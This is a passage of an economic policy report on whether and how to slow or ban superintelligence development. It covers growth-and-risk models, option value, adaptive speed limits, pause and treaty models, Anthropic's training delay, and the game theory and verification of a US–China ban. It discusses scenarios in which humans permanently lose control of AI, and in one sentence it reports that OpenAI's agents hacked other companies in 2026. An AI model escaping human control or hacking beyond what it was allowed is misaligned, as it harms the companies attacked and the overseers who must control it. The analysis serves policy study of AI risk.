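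If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain in the end and faster progress can't make it more likely. If the risk falls quickly enough at higher levels of technology, progress brings safety closer. Stopping at any level means living with that level's risk for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly resetting the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first after each reset, but people would go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough resets a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

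Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. Extra consumption matters less to them, and their lives become more valuable. Yearly risk therefore rises at first and later declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their model, civilization has a chance of lasting only if each 1% rise in consumption reduces the value of an additional dollar by more than 1%. They use 1.5% as a central estimate of that reduction.

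In one simulation, the risk to civilization starts at 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Civilization has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. That increase matters a lot if the future is enormously valuable, but a modest mistake about the danger of one new technology could easily outweigh it.

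Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of research spending, and that the cost of complying with US safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. This evidence mostly concerns ordinary hazards, whose victims can vote and sue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 on reducing existential risk specifically, though they think this greatly understates spending on everything that helps.

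The model gives only limited support for accepting a particular dangerous technology. In the model, speeding up all technologies together can reduce risk, but speeding up one of them may not. The safety measures that a rich society adopts in the model also include bans on risky production methods. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. A government could consistently ban one technology while encouraging growth in the rest of the economy.

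They also consider risks that come from developing a new technology instead of living with existing ones. If each development carries the same risk however quickly it happens, speed doesn't change the total risk, and the safest course is to stop before the dangerous developments. This version fits superintelligence better than the original, because most of the danger would come with its arrival. Waiting then adds risk only to the extent that other, existing dangers continue in the meantime, which brings us back to Binder's rule.

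The conclusions of *Existential Risk and Growth* have shifted somewhat between versions. In the 2020 original, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth could shorten a "time of perils" but warned that, under some conditions, no policy could prevent an eventual catastrophe. The latest version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that if a risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

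All this depends on governments spending their new wealth sensibly. According to a comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and may keep doing so however rich they become. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh says that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, because many of the benefits go to other countries and later generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if a powerful AI system's values become fixed before people recognize that growth is dangerous, the turn towards safety might never happen.

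Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long to keep using AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who already have plenty should not risk much for more. The tolerable risk is much higher if AI also makes people live longer. Longer life is therefore usually a stronger reason for taking the gamble than greater wealth, so it matters whose lives count.

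### Future generations and people now alive

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* objects to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work did much to popularize the view that future generations matter enormously, and in 2003 he showed that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. Häggström accuses him of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged, because readers will remember the advice to hurry while Bostrom can reply that he was only exploring one moral view.

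Bostrom states this restriction in the paper's subtitle. He has since told critics that he wouldn't endorse the restricted view all things considered, but that its implications are worth working out. The view also has serious defenders, who argue that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never exist aren't harmed by missing out on life.

Giving future generations even moderate weight changes the answer a great deal. Suppose someone values humanity's long-term future as much as *V* extra years of life for each person now alive. Without superintelligence, humanity has a 90% chance of keeping that future, and after a successful launch it is certain to keep it. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, launching now is better than never launching if

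(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *V*) > 40 + 0.9*V*

If *V* is zero, the highest acceptable risk is still 97%. It falls to 61% if *V* is 1,000 years and to 21% if *V* is 10,000. As *V* gets very large, it approaches 10%, which is the chance of losing the future without superintelligence. Bostrom's high cut-off therefore depends on a moral assumption that many people reject, including many who have never thought about the distant future but would be horrified by human extinction.

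Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people now alive want for themselves and others. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. That is a guess, and Bostrom could answer that people accept dangerous operations once they are seriously ill. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. His argument leaves out concern for people who haven't been born yet.

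The way the model adds up lives raises a further problem. Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 95% of people would be acceptable as long as the survivors lived 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 70. Almost nobody would approve of this. Someone might still accept a 5% chance of success for everyone, since each person would have the same odds, but that argument relies partly on fairness, so the average alone can't justify the choice.

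### Who may impose the gamble

A company or government that built superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, unlike a heart patient who decides whether to have an operation. Häggström argues that the builder should first get informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. He doesn't require unanimous consent, because that would amount to a permanent ban.

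Even people who cared only about their own survival and had the same beliefs about AI would have good reasons to disagree about when to launch it. If technology risk falls at 10% a year, Bostrom's timing formula gives a launch threshold of about 50% for someone with ten years left to live and about 14% for someone with 60. Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

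A majority vote wouldn't fully solve this, since healthy voters could deny dying people their only chance of a cure. A ban, like a launch, imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. But if humanity survives a ban, people can reconsider it later, which is impossible after a launch that kills everyone.

In practice, the builder may launch without asking anyone. A government that fears nuclear attack might see a 1% yearly risk to its own survival, even if the risk to humanity is only 0.1%. If the technology risk falls by 10% a year, under Binder's rule that government would launch when the risk reached 9%, while humanity would do better to wait until it reached 1%. Safety research that cut the technology risk from 15% to 5% could therefore bring the launch forward, although everyone else would still benefit from waiting. A ban could help by restraining the government until the risk had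 fallen to 1%, provided it could be enforced against a country that feared for its survival.

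## The case for temporary and conditional restrictions

Governments can usually restrict a technology without banning it permanently. They can forbid it for ten years, until developers pass a safety test, or only above a certain scale. Supporters of such restrictions accept that people lose the benefits of a useful technology while they wait, but think a few years' delay can be worthwhile if people learn enough in the meantime. A short ban is also more likely to last as long as it needs to, because it has fewer years in which to fail.

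### Option value

The economic argument for waiting began with decisions about developing land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that its owners could either preserve or develop. Owners who preserve it can still develop it later, but those who develop it can't restore it if they find out that it was more valuable in its natural state. Owners who expect to learn more should therefore be more reluctant to develop than the average benefits alone would suggest. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

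Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −400. Allowing it now is worth 90 − 40 = 50 on average. If people can find out which it is by waiting one period, they can adopt it only if it is safe. Waiting would then be worth 90 on average, or 81 if the delay loses a tenth of the value. Waiting without learning anything would be worth only 45, so the option value is 81 − 45 = 36.

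Now suppose the restriction might fail, and that a failed restriction is worth only 30, perhaps because the person who breaks it is careless. In the formula for break-even enforceability, *A* is 50, *H* is 81 and *F* is 30, so the restriction is worthwhile only if the probability that it holds is more than 20/51, or about 39%. A permanent ban is never worthwhile, because it is worth 0 if it holds and 30 if it fails, and both are less than 50.

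| Restriction | Worth if it holds | Break-even enforceability |
|---|---|---|
| One period, after which people know whether the technology is safe | 81 | 39% |
| The same, but with a 20% chance that nobody lifts it even if the technology is safe | 65 | 57% |
| One period, with a 50% chance of detecting the harm if there is any | 63 | 61% |
| One period, in which people learn nothing | 45 | never pays |
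| Permanent ban | 0 | never pays |

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since people may die for lack of the technology or a different catastrophe may happen first. Binder's timing rule addresses the second danger. In this example, the tenth subtracted for delay has to cover all such losses. If people are certain to learn the truth, waiting is better than allowing the technology immediately if the delay reduces its value by less than about 44%.

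### When expected learning justifies caution

Some technologies can be adopted by degrees. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied goods whose harm depends on how much people have used in total, as with carbon dioxide. In their model, people decide how much to use now, scientists then learn more about the harm, and people decide how much to use later. They found that expecting better information is a reason to use less in the meantime only under a fairly demanding condition.

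Expecting better information later has two opposite effects on what people do now. The information will help them avoid mistakes, so they expect to be better off and feel less need to hold back. But it also makes their future depend more on what scientists find, and people who dislike that uncertainty hold back to protect themselves against bad news.

The second effect is stronger if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes a gamble, and prudence measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. If *v* is the value they get from consumption, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. For people who feel the same about proportional gambles whether they are rich or poor, the condition holds exactly when they would accept an even chance of doubling or halving what they have. So people who are fairly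 tolerant of risk should respond to expected learning with more caution.

It is unclear whether real people meet this condition, which requires relative risk aversion below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100. The central value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model is 1.5, which is too high to meet the condition.

The effect can be large in either direction. In one simulation, people who meet the condition start out believing there is a 50% chance that the harm is serious. If they expect research to move that estimate to 70% or 30%, they cut their present use from 10 units to 4. If they also can't clean up what they have already released, they cut it to below 2. People who are more risk-averse sometimes use more now when they expect better information.

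Irreversibility by itself still favours caution, but other effects may outweigh it. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, irreversibility leads to more caution in a wider range of cases than economists had recognized, but not when people care strongly about keeping consumption steady over time. Arrow and Fisher's argument is therefore most useful for technologies where a single success could cause the whole catastrophe. For a technology that governments could introduce gradually, such as geoengineering, the expectation of knowing more in ten years isn't enough to justify a restriction today.

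### Learning by use

Sometimes people can't learn much about a technology's risks without using it. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans assumes that harm becomes visible only through use. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful. In his model, if half the economy uses it for a period and nobody sees any harm, the chance falls to about 5%, whereas under a ban it stays at 10%. He concludes that banning the use of a technology, or research on it, can be expensive compared with making developers pay for any harm afterwards. His conclusion is reasonable for ordinary damage, but when the harm could be extinction, liability has the same weakness as a tax.

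A small trial might be a good compromise. In the example above, suppose people introduce a tenth of the technology now, learn whether it is safe, and introduce the rest a period later if it is. If the harm is proportional to use, the trial is worth about 78, nearly as much as learning by waiting. But if even a small trial can cause the full loss of 400, it is worth only about 42, less than allowing the whole technology at once, because it creates the entire risk while delaying most of the benefit. Trials are therefore much more useful for a new industrial chemical than for a self-spreading virus.

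### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm can never scale back down. It learns about the technology both by scaling up, which risks lasting harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it tends to go too fast because it bears less than its share of the harm or gets more than its share of the gains.

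The regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the project itself with only the information it has, and makes that speed the maximum. The firm can go slower, and pays nothing as long as it stays within the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the limit adaptive because the regulator raises or lowers it as new evidence arrives.

They prove that no other policy, including a tax, gives society a better result in the worst case for what the firm might know and how little it might care about the harm. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than having the regulator run the project, and the speed limit does at least as well as that. If the firm knows more, it might choose to go slower than the limit. Since the firm cares less about harm than society does, anything that worries it enough to slow down would worry a well-informed regulator at least as much, so society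 doesn't lose from the firm's caution and may gain.

The guarantee doesn't protect against mistakes about the technology itself. The regulator has to start from an estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful, and if that estimate is far too low, the limit will be far too high.

Governments often announce strict policies and later abandon them. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator would have no reason to abandon this one, because the limit at each date is what the regulator would choose at that date. Other policies can offer the same worst-case guarantee, but the regulator would eventually want to change them. For example, if a policy rewarded the firm for growing up to the limit, the regulator could later do better by dropping the reward and letting a cautious firm stop early. This result assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it doesn't apply if lobbying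 changes those goals or voters elect a government that cares less about the danger.

The biggest gap is enforcement. In the model, a firm that exceeds the limit pays an infinite penalty, so no firm does. With any finite penalty, the guarantee fails, because Koh and Sanguanmoo put no upper bound on how much a firm might value the technology, and some possible firm would always rather risk the penalty. A secret project would also give the regulator no evidence, so the regulator would have less information when setting the limit for everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how a government would monitor and enforce a speed limit.

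But a speed limit might be easier to enforce than a complete ban, because developers who can work legally have less reason to hide. In the example with harm proportional to use, a limit that initially allows a tenth of the technology has a break-even enforceability of about 42%, compared with 39% for a complete one-period halt, so the limit would need only slightly better compliance to be the better policy.

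Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause in AI training was premature, since more powerful systems hadn't done significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents hacked other companies that summer.

### When a pause lowers total risk

Restrictions also give engineers time to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the treaty model described earlier, examines when this benefit outweighs the danger of waiting. The model covers the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Many of its inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including an 18-month length for this period at full speed and a 75% chance that humans permanently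 lose control of AI. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5% to 10% for similar outcomes, so the model's results are more useful for comparing policies than for judging the overall danger.

Each month, some of the risk comes from operating the current AI and some from moving to a stronger one. A pause removes the second part while it lasts, but the current AI remains in use. For a short pause, the reduction in total risk per month of waiting is

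*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the fraction of later risk that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the risk still ahead, and *w* is the monthly risk from the current AI. This is similar to the trade-off in Binder's rule. Gan measures *A* by adding up monthly risk rates, so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to about 1.39. At the start of the period, *m* is about 0.086 and *w* only about 0.002, so a month's pause lowers the total by about 0.12. A pause that begins after about month 16 raises it, because the AI is already dangerous and there is little risk left ahead for the research to reduce.

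The benefit of a pause depends heavily on what developers do during it. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40% if safety research continues at its usual level, and to 15% if developers also move the computing power they were using to improve AI into safety research.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful. Cutting the computing power for AI development enough to delay its completion by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, since each dangerous system stays in use for longer. A complete 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance by about five points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers later move through the most dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. People who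 worry about an abrupt end to a pause think that it would.

Bostrom suggested developing superintelligence quickly and pausing just before full deployment, when researchers have a powerful system to study. Gan's results mostly favour pausing earlier. Waiting helps substantially only if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and early findings also go out of date. If research productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

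### Promising both safety and speed

A government might want to promise a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development. In Gan's scenario, the combined risk from all companies may not exceed about 4.8% a month, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could catch up in about a year.

Without any safety research, the risk from just operating the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all the available computing power, so the research would take at least about 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows for development. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

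Gan also describes a policy that can meet them if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Developers spend the first year entirely on safety, then develop AI at the original pace while using all their spare computing power for safety research. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get no service until development is complete, and lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

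Under the version of the ceiling that Gan simulates, developers would need 25 extra months, more than twice what the deadline allows, if safety research were half as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a government that promises both a ceiling and a deadline should decide beforehand which to give up if the research goes badly.

The monthly ceiling is also weaker than it sounds. A risk of 4.8% a month adds up to about 77% over 30 months, so companies that always stayed just within the limit would be no safer overall than at full speed. The total is much lower in Gan's simulations only because the risk is far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem. But both kinds of limit require measuring how dangerous an AI system is, which is much harder than counting chips. Gan also assumes that developers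 obey the rules.

### Conditions for lifting a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The second condition addresses the objection that a company shouldn't risk everyone's lives without asking them. The statement sets no end date for the ban and doesn't specify how much agreement would count as a consensus or who would decide whether there was one.

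If scientists remain divided, the ban continues. A government could instead set an expiry date, so that the ban would end unless legislators voted to renew it. The better default depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. We can compare a strict test with a lenient one for the earlier example of a technology with a 10% chance of being harmful. Each test takes one period.

| Test | Chance of blocking a harmful technology | Chance of blocking a safe one | Worth if the harm is 400 | Worth if the harm is 4,000 |
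|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 55 | 39 |
| Lenient | 60% | 5% | 63 | −67 |

For the smaller harm, the lenient test is better because it blocks fewer safe technologies, but for the larger harm it is worse than a permanent ban. Demanding scientific consensus would be excessive for most inventions but makes sense for one that might kill everyone. The 2023 letter calling for a pause similarly argued that the required confidence should increase with the size of a system's potential effects.

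Another proposal would let development continue as long as each new system passes a review. The company would have to make a "safety case", a convincing argument that the system won't cause harm or escape human control, and outside auditors could halt its work until they were satisfied. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody currently knows how to make such an argument for an AI system capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on their own judgment while under great pressure to approve. Westover expects companies would keep taking the same risks, but with the auditors' approval.

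A weak test can be worse than no test. In the original example with a harm of 400, a test that never blocks a safe technology still has to catch at least 14% of harmful ones to make up for the delay. An approval that companies can always get catches none of them, so it only adds delay.

Westover also points out that even if a company never released a dangerous system, thieves could steal its research methods and use them to build something harmful. A review just before deployment may also come too late. The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's article on its blog, gave its own example in which a safety-case regime cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Much of this disagreement is about whether auditors would refuse approval.

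### Anthropic's delay

A company can also restrict itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next AI model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better security for the model and more confidence in its alignment (that it would behave as intended). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. The delay is conditional as well as temporary. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that the company will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, but Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

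Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on AI development as a whole is probably much smaller, because other companies can keep training models and postponing one large training run doesn't stop the research that leads to the next. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks it doesn't go far enough.

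Safety work done during the six weeks could matter more than the delay itself. At the rate Gan assumes, six extra weeks of safety research would remove about 12% of later risk, but only if the whole industry waited or at least adopted what Anthropic learned.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model more capable than any before it and using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that all AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 14-day and 60-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Both are well short of the extra year or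 two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. The comparison is a little unfair to a single company, since the others would continue even if it stopped. It is a better criticism of the longer waits Amodei wants everyone to adopt.

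Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune (2026) about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He called the slowdown a good first step, but wanted slowdowns to be predictable, verifiable and common to all the leading companies. Such slowdowns would take preparation. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, says that society may need "the option to buy time" and currently lacks the tools to do so. In the example at the beginning of this section, a one-period restriction with a 30% chance of holding isn't worth adopting. If better monitoring raised that chance to 50%, the restriction would be worth 55.5, compared with 50 for acceptance. A government could therefore justify spending up to 5.5 on monitoring before it knew whether the technology was dangerous.

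People also disagree about how long a slowdown would need to last. Lifland thinks making the risk from superintelligence very small would require slowing down for many years. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months at most, so a slowdown of many years would probably need China's agreement.

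## Whether rival states would keep a ban

The United States and China would each have reasons to keep a joint ban and reasons to break it. This report has so far treated enforceability (*e*) as a number to estimate and put into a formula. Between rival states, it depends on the kind of choice that game theory studies, in which each government considers what it could gain by cheating, what it expects the other to do, and what would happen if the other found out.

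### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

In *Part III* of a study of AI chips with built-in monitoring, Aarne and Petrie (2025) analyse a simple agreement between two powers, A and B, to restrict AI. Suppose the agreement is worth 100 to each side, winning an unrestricted race is worth 150, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Suppose also that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it doesn't, a side that breaks the agreement first has an 80% chance of winning, and each side has a 50% chance if both start together. A country that breaks the agreement alone can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 150 = 108, which is more than the 100 it gets if both sides keep the agreement. The table lists A's payoff first.

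| Race risk 10% | B complies | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 100, 100 | 27, 108 |
| A builds | 108, 27 | 68, 68 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B refrains (108 instead of 100) or builds (68 instead of 27), and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 68 each, although each would get 100 if neither built. Unless something changes these payoffs, *e* is close to zero.

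Now raise the risk of catastrophe to 30%.

| Race risk 30% | B complies | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 100, 100 | 21, 84 |
| A builds | 84, 21 | 53, 53 |

If B builds, A still does better by building. But if B complies, A now prefers to comply too. This trust game, also known as a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, one where both comply and one where both build, so *e* could be close to one or zero depending on what each side expects. A should comply only if it thinks B is at least 66% likely to do the same. If the risk were 50%, a 36% chance that B complies would be enough.

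In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game once the risk passes about 17%. Faster detection can have the same effect, because it shortens the head start a country gets by breaking the agreement. With a 10% risk, the agreement is stable if the first country to break it would win less than 74% of the time. Aarne and Petrie think good monitoring could plausibly achieve that.

They admit that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than these tables suggest. A country that is far ahead may also refuse to sign a ban, in which case its rival could offer concessions.

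### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a halt to superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race. A state that pauses develops nothing unsafe. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that its system causes a catastrophe for everyone. Four other variables describe the situation:

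- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser benefits just as much, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. A value of 2 means twice as bad.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how loosely a lead in capability translates into victory.

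The 15% figure is based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. The figure is a rough judgment because the surveys didn't cover a race between two states.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let *s* be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. Skipping safety work also gives a racer extra speed, which the model measures as *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state then prefers to pause when

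*C* > *Wq*(1 − exp(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1, if the rival pauses

*C* > *sWq*(exp(*B*) − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1, if the rival races

For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty (*W* = 1 and σ = 0.1), these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The next table shows what happens at different costs, including when one state has a large lead.

| Cost of losing control | Equal rivals | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
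|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues describe four worlds in which two rival states each choose whether to race or pause. Left to themselves, the states would keep a ban in Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing assurances. They might keep it in Trust, which is the trust game. They would break it in Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, because both states race. They would also break it in Subversion, where the leader is confident enough to pause but the other state sees the pause as its only chance of winning and races.

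Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 cuts the first threshold for equal rivals from 1.6 to about 0.8, so a promise to share the benefits of AI could make a ban more stable. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because neither side can be sure that it would win by sprinting.

In the model, a state that pauses can still win later, and safely. This makes restraint look easier than it would be under a long ban, when nobody gets the prize until the ban ends. Roussel and colleagues also leave out verification, although a government in the Trust world would badly want to know what its rival was doing.

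They argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing opinion polls, international summits and a 2023 US executive order on AI safety. This evidence is fairly weak. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. And because *C* is the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning, it may not have risen if leaders have become both more worried about AI and more impressed by what it could do for them.

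### Whether fear can stop a race that has begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. Suppose a government believes that its rival will deploy a dangerous AI system anyway, and a catastrophe would hurt the government equally whichever country caused it. The harm from a catastrophe then doesn't affect its choice between going first and coming second, so it races for the prize.

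In the payoff tables above, if B builds, A gets about two and a half times as much by building as by complying, whether the risk is 10% or 30%. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which states deploy even though they expect a net loss, and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because they don't reduce the reward for winning.

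Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two results are compatible, because the RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already accelerating. Together they suggest that the same ban could have a high *e* if states adopted it early and a low *e* if they tried to adopt it during a race, unless each could show the other that it had stopped.

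Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer while the other races. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because the careful country might still win, which is why a high enough cost leads to Safe Harmony. In Tan's model, restraint only lets the rival win. Tan's assumption seems better suited to a country that has no realistic chance of winning while being careful, and Roussel and colleagues' to a country with a comfortable lead.

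Tan agrees that sharing the prize would help. He expects verification to slow a race during development, but worries that in the final stage one side might attempt a breakout, advancing while the other still complies.

### What follows detection

The strategist Fred Iklé studied this problem for nuclear weapons. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government from violating an agreement unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He made the same point the following year in "After Detection—What?"

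Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, explains Iklé's distinction between two military responses to cheating on an agreement. A restorative response brings back the situation before the agreement. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, because a cheater might gain a lot if nobody noticed and end up no worse off if somebody did. A punitive response goes further, for example with a large military build-up. It deters better, but the injured country has to make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting a more dangerous rivalry.

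Iklé expected economic sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. An injured government might also decide that its other business with the violator mattered more than punishing something already done.

Roberts adds that states rarely help to punish a violation that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, for example, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. A state that broke a ban to build superintelligence could threaten everyone, so a coalition against it should be easier to build, but its members would have to believe that the state had cheated. Roberts reports that many American allies had come to distrust US evidence of cheating, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet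 Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals that fear secret cheating could agree to inspections thorough enough to expose it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this would always work if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying. A government that immediately discovered cheating could respond as it would have without an agreement. It would be no worse off militarily, and until then both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race. The inspections wouldn't need to be perfect, because a cheater would risk losing those savings.

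Inspectors who visit a military base to look for one weapon may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected country from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country is tempted to exploit what it learns. If any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible.

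Their clearest example is Iraq, which obstructed inspectors for years even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. To prove this, it would have had to let inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security while the United States was trying to organize his overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

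The conflict between the two requirements is worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easily mistaken for something legal, and when it happens near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman don't discuss AI, but their theory suggests mixed prospects for verifying a ban on AI training. Large data centres are easy to find, but to confirm that nobody is using one for forbidden training, inspectors might have to learn about its military uses or the methods behind a country's best AI systems.

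Governments have some ways to check compliance while exposing fewer secrets. They can use instruments that reveal only whether a banned item is present, as American negotiators did in the 1980s with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. They can hire a neutral inspector, if both governments trust it not to leak information or take sides. Better satellites and other remote monitoring reduce the need for visits.

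As Glaeser and Shleifer argued, a broader ban can be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman point out that between the world wars, the great powers couldn't easily tell military from civilian vehicles. Banning all motor vehicles would have required much less intrusive inspection but would have cost their economies a great deal. A ban on all large collections of AI chips would involve the same kind of tradeoff.

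In this theory, states keep their agreements because they sign only those that neither side would want to break. However, they sign very few. Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods of rivalry that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which supports their claim that the trade-off is common, though domestic politics clearly matters too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to make agreements they had previously done without.

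### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's treaty model adds the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree that for 36 months they will stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Each values its survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at another 4. They share this control equally unless one of them successfully breaks out of the agreement.

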